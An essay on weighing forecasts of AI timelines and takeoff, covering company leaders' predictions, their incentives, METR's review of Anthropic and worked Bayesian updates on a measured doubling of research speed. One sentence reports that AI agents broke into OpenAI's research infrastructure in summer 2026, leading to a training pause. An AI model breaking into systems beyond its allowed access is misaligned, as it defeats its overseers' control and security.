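Suppose 300 people each publish one bold forecast. Thirty of them have real insight and are right half the time, while the other 270 are right 5% of the time. On average, 15 of the insightful forecasters and 13 or 14 of the others will be right. A correct bold forecast therefore raises the chance that the forecaster has real insight from 10% to just over 50%, which still leaves nearly an even chance that the forecaster was lucky.

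Kokotajlo's record is stronger evidence than one lucky forecast. He published the whole story in advance, and it contained many separate claims. OpenAI hired him about a year later, when most of the dates in the story were still in the future. But the claims weren't independent, because many would come true together if language models kept improving quickly.

Selection can also affect which historical examples are cited. The AI Futures Project writes that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record, and names Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil's date is 2029, and Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028. Moravec's first prediction failed and the other dates have not arrived, so the praise depends on how believable those later dates look today.

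Forecasts that looked too aggressive can also come to look better. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and identifies revenue as the essay's clearest miss. The essay predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, while the best figure was $60 billion. A reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two was hardly a disaster, especially since it wasn't yet April.

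### Takeoff forecasts that have not come due

These results show who was right about benchmarks and revenue, but they are very little help in judging who is right about takeoff. No forecast of how long takeoff will last can be scored yet, because AI has not reached the level at which takeoff would start. The only forecasts of human-level AI or superintelligence that can be scored are those whose dates have passed without it, such as Good's for the twentieth century and Moravec's for 2010. Those forecasts were wrong about when it would arrive, which is no evidence about what will happen once it does.

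A forecaster with a good record on AI capabilities may not be good at predicting takeoff speed. Two forecasters could have agreed on every benchmark result up to 2026 while one expected AI progress to slow after full automation and the other expected it to speed up, so scoring their forecasts from the past 18 months could not show which of them was right about takeoff. Someone who predicted the faster trend in 2025 deserves credit for that, but people on either side of the takeoff dispute could have made the same prediction.

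In December 2025, Kokotajlo also said that he trusted his group's model less for takeoff speeds than for timelines, and that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff in the following year. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. These forecasts have definite probabilities, but if the automated coder arrives at his August median of January 2030, nobody can score the first until 2031 or the second until 2033.

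Of the graded predictions, the one most closely related to takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this to be well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. This prediction is harder to score than one about a benchmark or a company's revenue, because even its starting value was still in dispute nearly a year after they made it.

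## Weighing what AI companies say about timelines

Because nobody can yet score a takeoff forecast, readers may want to rely on people who might know more than they do. Staff at the leading AI companies use unreleased models and see research results months before outsiders do. The companies' leaders have forecast short timelines for years, and some people argue that their current forecasts deserve belief because earlier ones proved accurate.

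### The argument from past accuracy

The leaders themselves usually claim something narrower. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary school arithmetic. He argued that if the exponential improvement continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He called continued improvement "not certain", but said it "now has a decade-long track record supporting it". In March 2026 Anthropic similarly argued that its improvements were compounding, and that extremely powerful AI was therefore "coming far sooner than many think".

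Both statements appeal to a trend's track record, which is different from the track record of the people who forecast from it. A steady trend is good evidence that AI will be more capable next year, but to predict when AI will be able to do all of AI research, a forecaster must also estimate how far along the trend that ability lies. For example, if time horizons double every four months, Kokotajlo brings the date of an automated coder about six months closer just by requiring a one-year horizon instead of a three-year one.

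Amodei did once say that a specific forecast of his had come true, and it is a good place to start checking the record.

### How the forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. According to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, he said in October that the 90% prediction had "absolutely" come true. An analysis on the forum LessWrong disagreed. It accepted that AI's share at Anthropic was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but only if the count included all useful code, such as scripts run once and thrown away. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast as false.

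Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. His forecast clearly failed for the world's code as a whole, but it was closer at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code by May 2026. Anthropic explains that its leaders' higher figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments, while the 80% covers only production code that it could trace to Claude. For Anthropic, the forecast was roughly right but probably came true several months late. It was a poor guide to productivity, since Anthropic's staff reported around the time the deadline passed that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster.

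It is harder to tell how likely Anthropic thought its best-known forecast was, because the company worded it in several ways. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares them. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", citing an earlier essay by Amodei. The essay says only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In its formal submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that such AI "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, whereas "could" might mean 25%. Redwood assumed about 50%.

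Amodei used "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. Redwood inferred that such AI could do virtually all AI research without human help. It proposed counting the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do this at the start of July 2027. In November 2025, it gave the forecast about a 6% chance.

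Redwood also worked out what would probably have to happen along the way by compressing the remaining events of the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of the time.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI's help | Length of engineering task AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

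Whether events have kept up depends on which evidence we use. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a twelvefold uplift in October, well ahead of the second column. Records of finished work are far behind the third column. In October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, below even the March checkpoint. Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 points in six months, but Claude judged the results and people could step in with new instructions. The work records deserve more weight than the polls, so powerful AI will probably not arrive by early 2027.

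AI has already proved unsolved theorems, which was part of the description. Redwood was probably right about the date but too cautious about the pace. It extrapolated a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI had reached both by May. It also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion in early 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July 2026.

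Anthropic's wording has since become more cautious. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that the company, in its safety plans, considers it plausible that AI could "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Dramatic acceleration is much easier to achieve than full automation, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may not be far from that acceleration.

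Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has a clearer record. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". The first year has passed, and the second has less than four weeks left. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by then, his "for sure", read as a probability of 100%, will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

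Companies have also sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but added that "we may totally fail at this goal" (post preserved in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

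Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. Altman's post contained no definition, so readers couldn't have known in advance what would count as failure. OpenAI's definition is also easy to meet, because it sets no minimum success rate and allows a person to steer. It is reasonable to say OpenAI met the goal, but meeting one this flexible is little evidence that it will meet the next.

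In August 2026 Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was explaining why AI hadn't disrupted software businesses soon after GPT-4, as he had expected. The economy has "so much inertia", he said, and society will adapt slowly "even with this incredible technology". Asianet Newsable presented his remark as an admission that AI companies might have overestimated the industry's growth, but it was about AI's impact, and he hadn't become less optimistic about its capabilities. The same month, according to Lockwood, who collects such predictions, Altman said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

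### Claims still to be scored

Several company forecasts have not yet been proved right or wrong. In one, from an essay passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that AI that autonomously builds the next generation may be "only 1–2 years away".

| Claim | Due | Problem for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: superintelligence "for sure" | End of 2026 | Little, given his definition |
| Altman: an internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Altman decides what counts |
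| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027, or July 2027 on Redwood's reading | The wording varies between "expect" and "could" |
| Amodei: AI autonomously builds the next generation | About early 2028 | "May" gives no probability |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, with a definition that may change |
| Clark: AI research with no human involvement, 60% or more | End of 2028 | Needs a test of "no human involvement" |

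The last claim is the most useful because it includes a probability. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a "60%+" chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A few days later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he offered a plainer test, in which someone tells the system to make a better version of itself and it does so with no further help. This test is easier to score, because people could argue that a system "could plausibly" build its successor even if none has ever done so.

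The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027. therandomarchivist reports that in October Clark moved his preferred year from 2028 to 2027 after seeing new results on AI's research judgement. One result came from TasteVal, a benchmark on which AI's performance had been doubling every three months by one measure but only every 14.6 months by a stricter one.

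Clark wrote that he had based his original estimate mainly on public information, such as a test in which AI agents fine-tuned small language models. The agents' versions scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions that human experts had trained. Outsiders can therefore judge the argument for themselves, and Clark's job adds little to it. He accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but his main argument, which Anthropic also made a month later, is that it can drive progress without them.

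Clark also expected that within a year or two an AI would train its own successor from start to finish, at least with small models. In a public contest in October 2026, ten AI agents each received an untuned language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned their model into a working assistant. The best agent closed 76% of the gap between the untuned model and a professionally trained version. This is a step towards Clark's forecast, but the contest covered only the last part of training a model.

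The outcome at the end of 2028 will be weak evidence about Clark's judgement, because an event with a 60% chance of happening still fails to happen four times in ten. A forecaster should also record the exact wording now. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was predicting recursive self-improvement by March 2028, but in September OpenAI described its goal as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". Such a system could meet OpenAI's goal without fulfilling Clark's forecast.

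### Why a predictable statement tells us little

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that short timelines are correct, and then an AI company announces that it expects superintelligence soon. The company would be 95% likely to say so if short timelines are correct, and still 80% likely if they are wrong, because it needs investors and its staff believe in what they are building.

In 1,000 such situations, short timelines would be correct in 300, and the company would announce them in 285 of those. It would also announce them in 560 of the 700 where they are wrong. Of the 845 announcements, 285 would be right, so an announcement should raise the forecaster's belief in short timelines from 30% to only 34%.

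A statement from the company that superintelligence was a long way off would be far more informative. Under the same assumptions, it would cut the forecaster's belief from 30% to about 10%. Altman's August remark would have been strong evidence for longer timelines if he had been talking about capabilities.

When five executives at one company make such announcements, the last four add very little to the first, because all five see the same data and own shares in the same business. If the forecaster mistakenly treated the announcements as independent, they would raise their estimate to 50%.

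The 80% figure is invented, but a company's past statements help to estimate the real value. Musk has predicted superintelligence within about a year several times, so he would evidently say it whether or not it was true. A forecast of fast progress is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that has sometimes forecast slow progress.

### Incentives and private knowledge

Critics say the companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, issued its June warning about recursive self-improvement just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had also filed for a listing. Marcus told Daily Sabah that the two companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline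 its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

Frightening forecasts didn't deter investors. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had kept warning about AI even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture regulators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily verify how much it gave up.

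Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays. In summer 2026, after AI agents broke into its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But such measures can involve less sacrifice than they appear to. When OpenAI then restricted work on its Astra model, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Staff resignations are also evidence of sincerity. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over its work on self-improving AI. Still, Coxon and Amodei may both believe what they say and be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive.

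Companies can also have a reason to play down fast progress. It attracts investors, but it can also trigger expensive duties under a company's own safety policy. In August, Anthropic was less frank about AI speeding up its research in its public risk report than in the private version. A forecaster who assumed that every company statement was hype would have adjusted the public report's claims in the wrong direction. It is better to ask who a statement is for and what the company wants from that audience.

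The best argument for listening to the companies is that they know things outsiders don't. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks why so many people needed METR's report before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, so people who had believed Anthropic's figure were closer to METR's estimate than people who had discounted it.

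This is good evidence that companies can be trusted about how fast they are moving now, but much weaker evidence that the dates they predict are right. A company knows how good its unreleased models are, which may put it several months ahead of outsiders, but it has no such advantage in predicting whether ideas will become harder to find in 2028. Mowshowitz, who takes the companies' statements very seriously, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50%.

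Mowshowitz also writes that past predictive failures are not what matters. That is sensible advice for someone deciding how to prepare, since the danger doesn't depend on who forecast it. But Musk's earlier dates are nearly all the evidence available for deciding how much weight to give his next one.

### How far outsiders can check

Outsiders can test some company statements much more fully than others. The table ranks five kinds of statement from hardest to easiest to check.

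| Kind of statement | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's date | Nothing until the date arrives, and then only if the wording is clear | The executive's judgement |
| A staff poll | The question and the number of replies | That people can judge their own speed |
| A published metric | The definition, and whether the trend continues | The company's records and its choice of what to publish |
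| A formal rating | The threshold, and similar tests on the released model | The company's tests and how it interprets them |
| Outside access | The reviewers' reasoning, where the company lets them publish it | The reviewers, and the company's choice of what to show them |

A published metric is most useful when a company repeats the same test on every model. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so frontier training isn't getting 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still fair because the test didn't change.

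It is also a good sign when a company publishes unflattering figures. Naam drew some of his best evidence against a fast takeoff from OpenAI's records of failed tasks.

Ratings compare a model with a threshold that the company set before testing it. According to therandomarchivist, OpenAI released its first model with a "High" rating for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. In 2025 OpenAI had defined this threshold as help comparable to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer, which is far short of replacing the researchers. In one test Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 43%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol managed 15% and didn't get the rating, so the process can at least distinguish between two models. A High rating also creates work for OpenAI, which said it had strengthened its security. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran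 the test, and short experiments on a small model may be weak evidence about training a frontier one.

Outside reviewers can find faults that others can't see. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR, which saw additional private material, concluded in a review published in May that the evidence was "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided almost no information about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

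METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument didn't support it, and readers couldn't have found the counting mistake from the public report alone. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and measures that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

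Access on these terms is still at the company's discretion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that company policy determines what access groups like METR get, and that critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Mother Jones considers the arrangement far less independent than bank examination. According to Olson, Anthropic refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model in the weeks before the company's share listing.

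## Updating a forecast on early signs of self-improvement

Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known forecasters had announced much earlier dates for automated AI research, while others hardly changed theirs. Both responses can be reasonable, because evidence should change a forecast only as far as it was unexpected, and the forecasters had expected different things. To judge a revision, we need to know which explanations the forecaster considered, how likely the evidence was under each, and what date each implies.

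### Three explanations for a measured doubling

Suppose a forecaster reads that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. One explanation is a compounding speed-up, in which AI makes research faster and faster research produces better AI, so the pace keeps rising.

Another possibility is a one-off lift, in which the pace really has doubled but will now stay level. Heavier spending could cause this, and so could AI tools if their benefits have levelled off. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

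Most of the doubling could also be a measurement artefact. The true pace might have risen by only a fifth, with the rest of the apparent increase coming from one unusually large model or from benchmarks that favour easily checked tasks.

The forecaster writes down how likely each explanation seemed before the report, and how likely a measured doubling would be if that explanation were true. For each explanation, the forecaster multiplies these two probabilities and divides the result by the sum of the products for all the explanations to get the updated probability. The figures in this table are invented.

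| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of measuring a doubling | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that compounds | 20% | 50% | 10% | 37% |
| One-off lift | 30% | 40% | 12% | 44% |
| Artefact of measurement | 50% | 10% | 5% | 19% |

The products add up to 27%, so the belief in a compounding speed-up becomes 10 ÷ 27, or 37%.

The report is mainly evidence against an artefact. It is much weaker evidence that the speed-up compounds, because a measured doubling is likely whether the pace is still rising or has risen once and stopped. The odds of a compounding speed-up against a one-off lift rise only from 2:3 to 5:6. This small rise comes from the table's assumption that a single cause, such as a burst of hiring, would less often produce a change as large as a doubling.

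The result depends most on the 10% in the bottom row. If a false doubling were 30% likely, the probability of an artefact would fall only from 50% to 41%. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting a change of pace, and it gave false alarms 38% of the time, so someone who relies only on the published index scores should probably use a figure nearer 30%. A figure of 10% makes sense only for someone who trusts METR's reading of the private data, most of which Anthropic redacted.

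### From beliefs to dates

Suppose one milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is four years away at the old pace, and a second, such as superintelligence, would take another eight years at that pace. Both numbers are invented.

| Pace compared with the old one | Years to the first milestone | Further years to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times, steady | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1.9 times, steady | 2.1 | 4.2 |
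| 1.9 times at first, doubling every year | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If the pace is steady, the time needed is the amount of progress required divided by the pace. If the pace instead starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, after t years the company has made 1.9 × (2^t − 1) ÷ 0.693 years of old-pace progress. This total reaches four when t is about 1.3.

An artefact corresponds to the row for 1.2 times, a one-off lift to the row for a steady 1.9, and compounding to the last row. Weighted by the forecaster's beliefs, the average wait falls by only about six months, from 2.6 years before the report to 2.0 years after it. But the chance of reaching the first milestone within 18 months nearly doubles, from 20% to 37%. Someone who has to prepare for an early arrival should care more about that chance than about the average.

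The table also shows why the level of the speed-up matters for timelines while its growth matters for takeoff. Raising a steady pace from 1.2 to 1.9 brings the first milestone more than a year closer, but the takeoff after it is still slow, at over four years. If the pace also doubles every year, the first milestone comes only about ten months earlier still, but the takeoff shrinks to about 14 months.

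This assumes that the pace doesn't jump when AI takes over all the research. It might, because the company would suddenly have many more researchers. So a steady pace today doesn't rule out a fast takeoff later, although it gives no reason to expect one.

Evidence of growth also takes time to collect. If the pace doubled every year, it would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 in the next six months, which is still inside the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that METR gave for its October estimate. After a year it would be 3.8, which is much easier to distinguish from 1.9, but by then the first milestone would be less than four months away.

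### Deciding in advance what would change a forecast

In April 2026, Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's poll about fourfold uplift gave an unusually clear example of how to prepare for such evidence. If staff were doing everything four times as fast, the author's median for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and the median for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years away to about 2.5. Redwood's own guess at the uplift was much lower, so it did not change the dates.

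The post specified in advance which quantity mattered, what value would change the forecast, and by how much. This makes it harder to decide, after a new result comes in, that it confirms what one already believed. It also shows people who disagree what to measure. Redwood expected that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if they learned that the uplift was much lower than they thought.

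On its own, the 1.75-fold pace that Redwood calculated for such an uplift would cut four years to 2.3 and five years to 2.9, but Redwood's dates were earlier than both. According to a note in the post, the change comes almost entirely from concluding that AI is further along than its author had realised. A model that could speed people up fourfold would already have many of the abilities that an automated coder needs. Evidence about the pace of research is therefore also evidence about how much research is left, and a forecaster who only divides by the new pace will shorten the timeline too little.

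The gap between Redwood's two dates would hardly change, going from one year to 1.2 years. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the expected gap, but we would expect a small change if a high level of uplift is stronger evidence about timelines than about takeoff.

METR's report came close to meeting Redwood's condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, almost the 1.75 in Redwood's example. Counting 1.3 years from October 2026 would put the automated coder in early 2028.

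A forecaster can write a similar rule for the next piece of evidence. Suppose METR repeats its investigation in a year, and the forecaster decides now that an estimate above 3 would be 60% likely if the speed-up compounds and 5% likely otherwise. Such a result would raise the belief in compounding from 37% to 88%. If an estimate of about 2 would be 15% likely under compounding, 60% under a one-off lift and 20% under an artefact, it would cut the belief in compounding from 37% to about 15%.

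### Counting the same evidence twice

After reading METR's report, the forecaster might look at Anthropic's index scores, its staff polls and its statement that it might soon cross its acceleration threshold, all of which support METR's findings. If the forecaster treats these as three more independent findings, each as strong as the report, the probability they give to a compounding speed-up rises from 37% to 62%, and the probability they give to an artefact falls from 19% to about 0.2%.

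That is far too confident. METR had already used the index scores and the polls, and relied on Anthropic for its data. Anthropic presumably based its statement on the same internal records. If those records are misleading, all four sources could be wrong.

Private remarks can have the same problem. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an October interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described talking to someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, based on inside information they couldn't discuss. METR was then at the company examining internal data. The remark and the report might well rest on the same facts. If so, anyone who has read the report learns little from the remark.

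Forecasters also influence one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt for help with her post on METR's findings. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Discussing evidence with well-informed friends is sensible, but five alarmed reactions to the same report are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

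OpenAI's November report is more independent, since a different company produced it from its own records. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on an index similar to the one METR used. Suppose that result was 20% likely if the speed-up compounds, 30% likely after a one-off lift and 60% likely if Anthropic's doubling was an artefact. The forecaster's probabilities for these three explanations would then go from 37%, 44% and 19% to 23%, 42% and 35%. The change should be smaller for someone who thinks Anthropic uses AI better than OpenAI does, because a real doubling at Anthropic would then be weaker evidence of what to expect at OpenAI.

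Revenue is another separate source of evidence, because it depends on what customers will pay. Patel's November interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) covers why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Customers can take months to make use of a better model, so slower revenue growth doesn't refute METR, but forecasters should still count it, even though it points the other way.

### News that was already expected

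METR's report was the biggest reason for many of November's revisions, but much of its content was already public. A forecaster who had believed Anthropic's own speed-up estimate of about 1.7 learned only that the estimate had risen to 1.9, which brings a milestone four years away at the old pace three months closer. A forecaster who had assumed no speed-up should move the same milestone almost two years closer.

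In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz calls the investigation "the null METR report", meaning that it found what the published curves and the companies' staff had already suggested, and he made only minor updates in response. His criticism is fair to people who had ignored the earlier figures, but less fair to those who had discounted them because they came from Anthropic, since METR's check gave them a reason to stop discounting them.

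Some forecasters had expected the opposite. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed. A result this surprising should change a forecast a lot if it is real, but the surprise is also a reason to suspect the measurement. If a forecaster gives a real acceleration a 4% chance and thinks the test gives a false alarm 10% of the time, a positive result should raise that chance to only about 29%, even if the test never misses a real acceleration. To go above 50%, the forecaster would need to trust the test more or have other evidence that agrees with it.

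Repeated surprises in the same direction are a stronger reason to update than a single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, but that this alone was not much of a reason to update, since some models will always be large jumps. The case became stronger when Opus 4.6, and probably the next versions of Codex, beat expectations again. A forecaster whose predictions of AI capabilities keep turning out too low should raise them until they are too high about as often as too low, and should shorten their timelines now if they expect next month's news to shorten them.

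### Extending a short trend

Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But even if progress starts at 1.9 times the old pace and that pace doubles yearly, the first year contains only about 2.7 years of progress at the old pace. Superintelligence would arrive within that year only if it were already less than three years away at the old pace, or if the pace grew much more steeply.

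Mowshowitz quotes Todd's finding that if the trend in Anthropic's automation index continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the published figures cover only half a year, which is too short to show whether the last tenth of the work will take as long to automate as the first tenth or ten times as long.

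The length of each doubling usually matters more than the starting value. In the coding method that Lifland and colleagues used in August, Kokotajlo's inputs needed about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each. The total would be 13 months if each doubling took three months and 34 if each took eight. Halving the starting value would add only one doubling, or five months. A doubling time estimated from a year or two of data could easily be wrong by a few months, so such a forecast needs a wide range even if everyone agrees on how much AI helps today.

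### How forecasters moved in November

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed revision. In August it had said its timelines had barely changed. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* unanimously forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

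Lifland and colleagues reasoned that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, they had judged that AI's help with research was well behind the scenario's forecast. They said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The faster pace alone can't explain Lifland's revision. In November 2026, his earlier median of mid-2030 was about three and a half years away. Research at 1.9 times the pace would bring that date forward to September 2028, or to about January 2028 if the pace then doubled every year. Even these dates are too early, because his earlier median already allowed for some acceleration. To reach 2027, he must also have concluded that less research remains than he had thought, the same conclusion Redwood said it would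 draw.

The group's forecast for TED-AI is a claim about takeoff as well as timelines. If the group thinks SAR is only somewhat more likely than not in 2027, and gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year, it must expect only months between them in most cases. METR's report is much better evidence for the timeline than for such a short gap.

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel, speaking only for himself, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. His main reasons were AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science research, and the reports from METR and Anthropic. He also pointed out that the pace had doubled even though ideas were getting harder to find and compute was limited. The measured pace already includes the effects of both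 obstacles, so they haven't yet cancelled AI's contribution, but they could later, particularly if the supply of chips stops growing.

Patel had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that current AI lacks basic learning abilities, which makes it less useful. In a 13 November essay, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* adds that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's report can't have first changed his mind, because he had already told the October interviewer that AI would match people across all cognitive domains in "a couple years".

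Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought people had updated too much. He thought only part of the updating came from people catching up on evidence they had missed. He advised preparing both for great disruption in 2027 and for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking from soonest to latest.

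| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Lifland | Median of 2027 for SAR |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if development doesn't slow |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | Less than a 50% chance of SAR in 2027, but not far below |
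| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

### The premise that divides them

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 20%. That difference is smaller than Erdil's median of 2040 suggests. Moving from 20% to 50% means moving from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 1, so Erdil would reach 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. Both men said that even the lower probability calls for serious planning.

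Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". This is a software explosion that continues over many orders of magnitude, even with a roughly fixed supply of outside data, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks automating research would probably accelerate progress a lot, and that faster research would soon remove weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data.

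METR's finding can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing. Erdil could accept the whole report and still expect the acceleration to fade when AI has to rely on better software alone. In terms of the growth equation, he doubts that returns to research will stay above 1 long enough, or that extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

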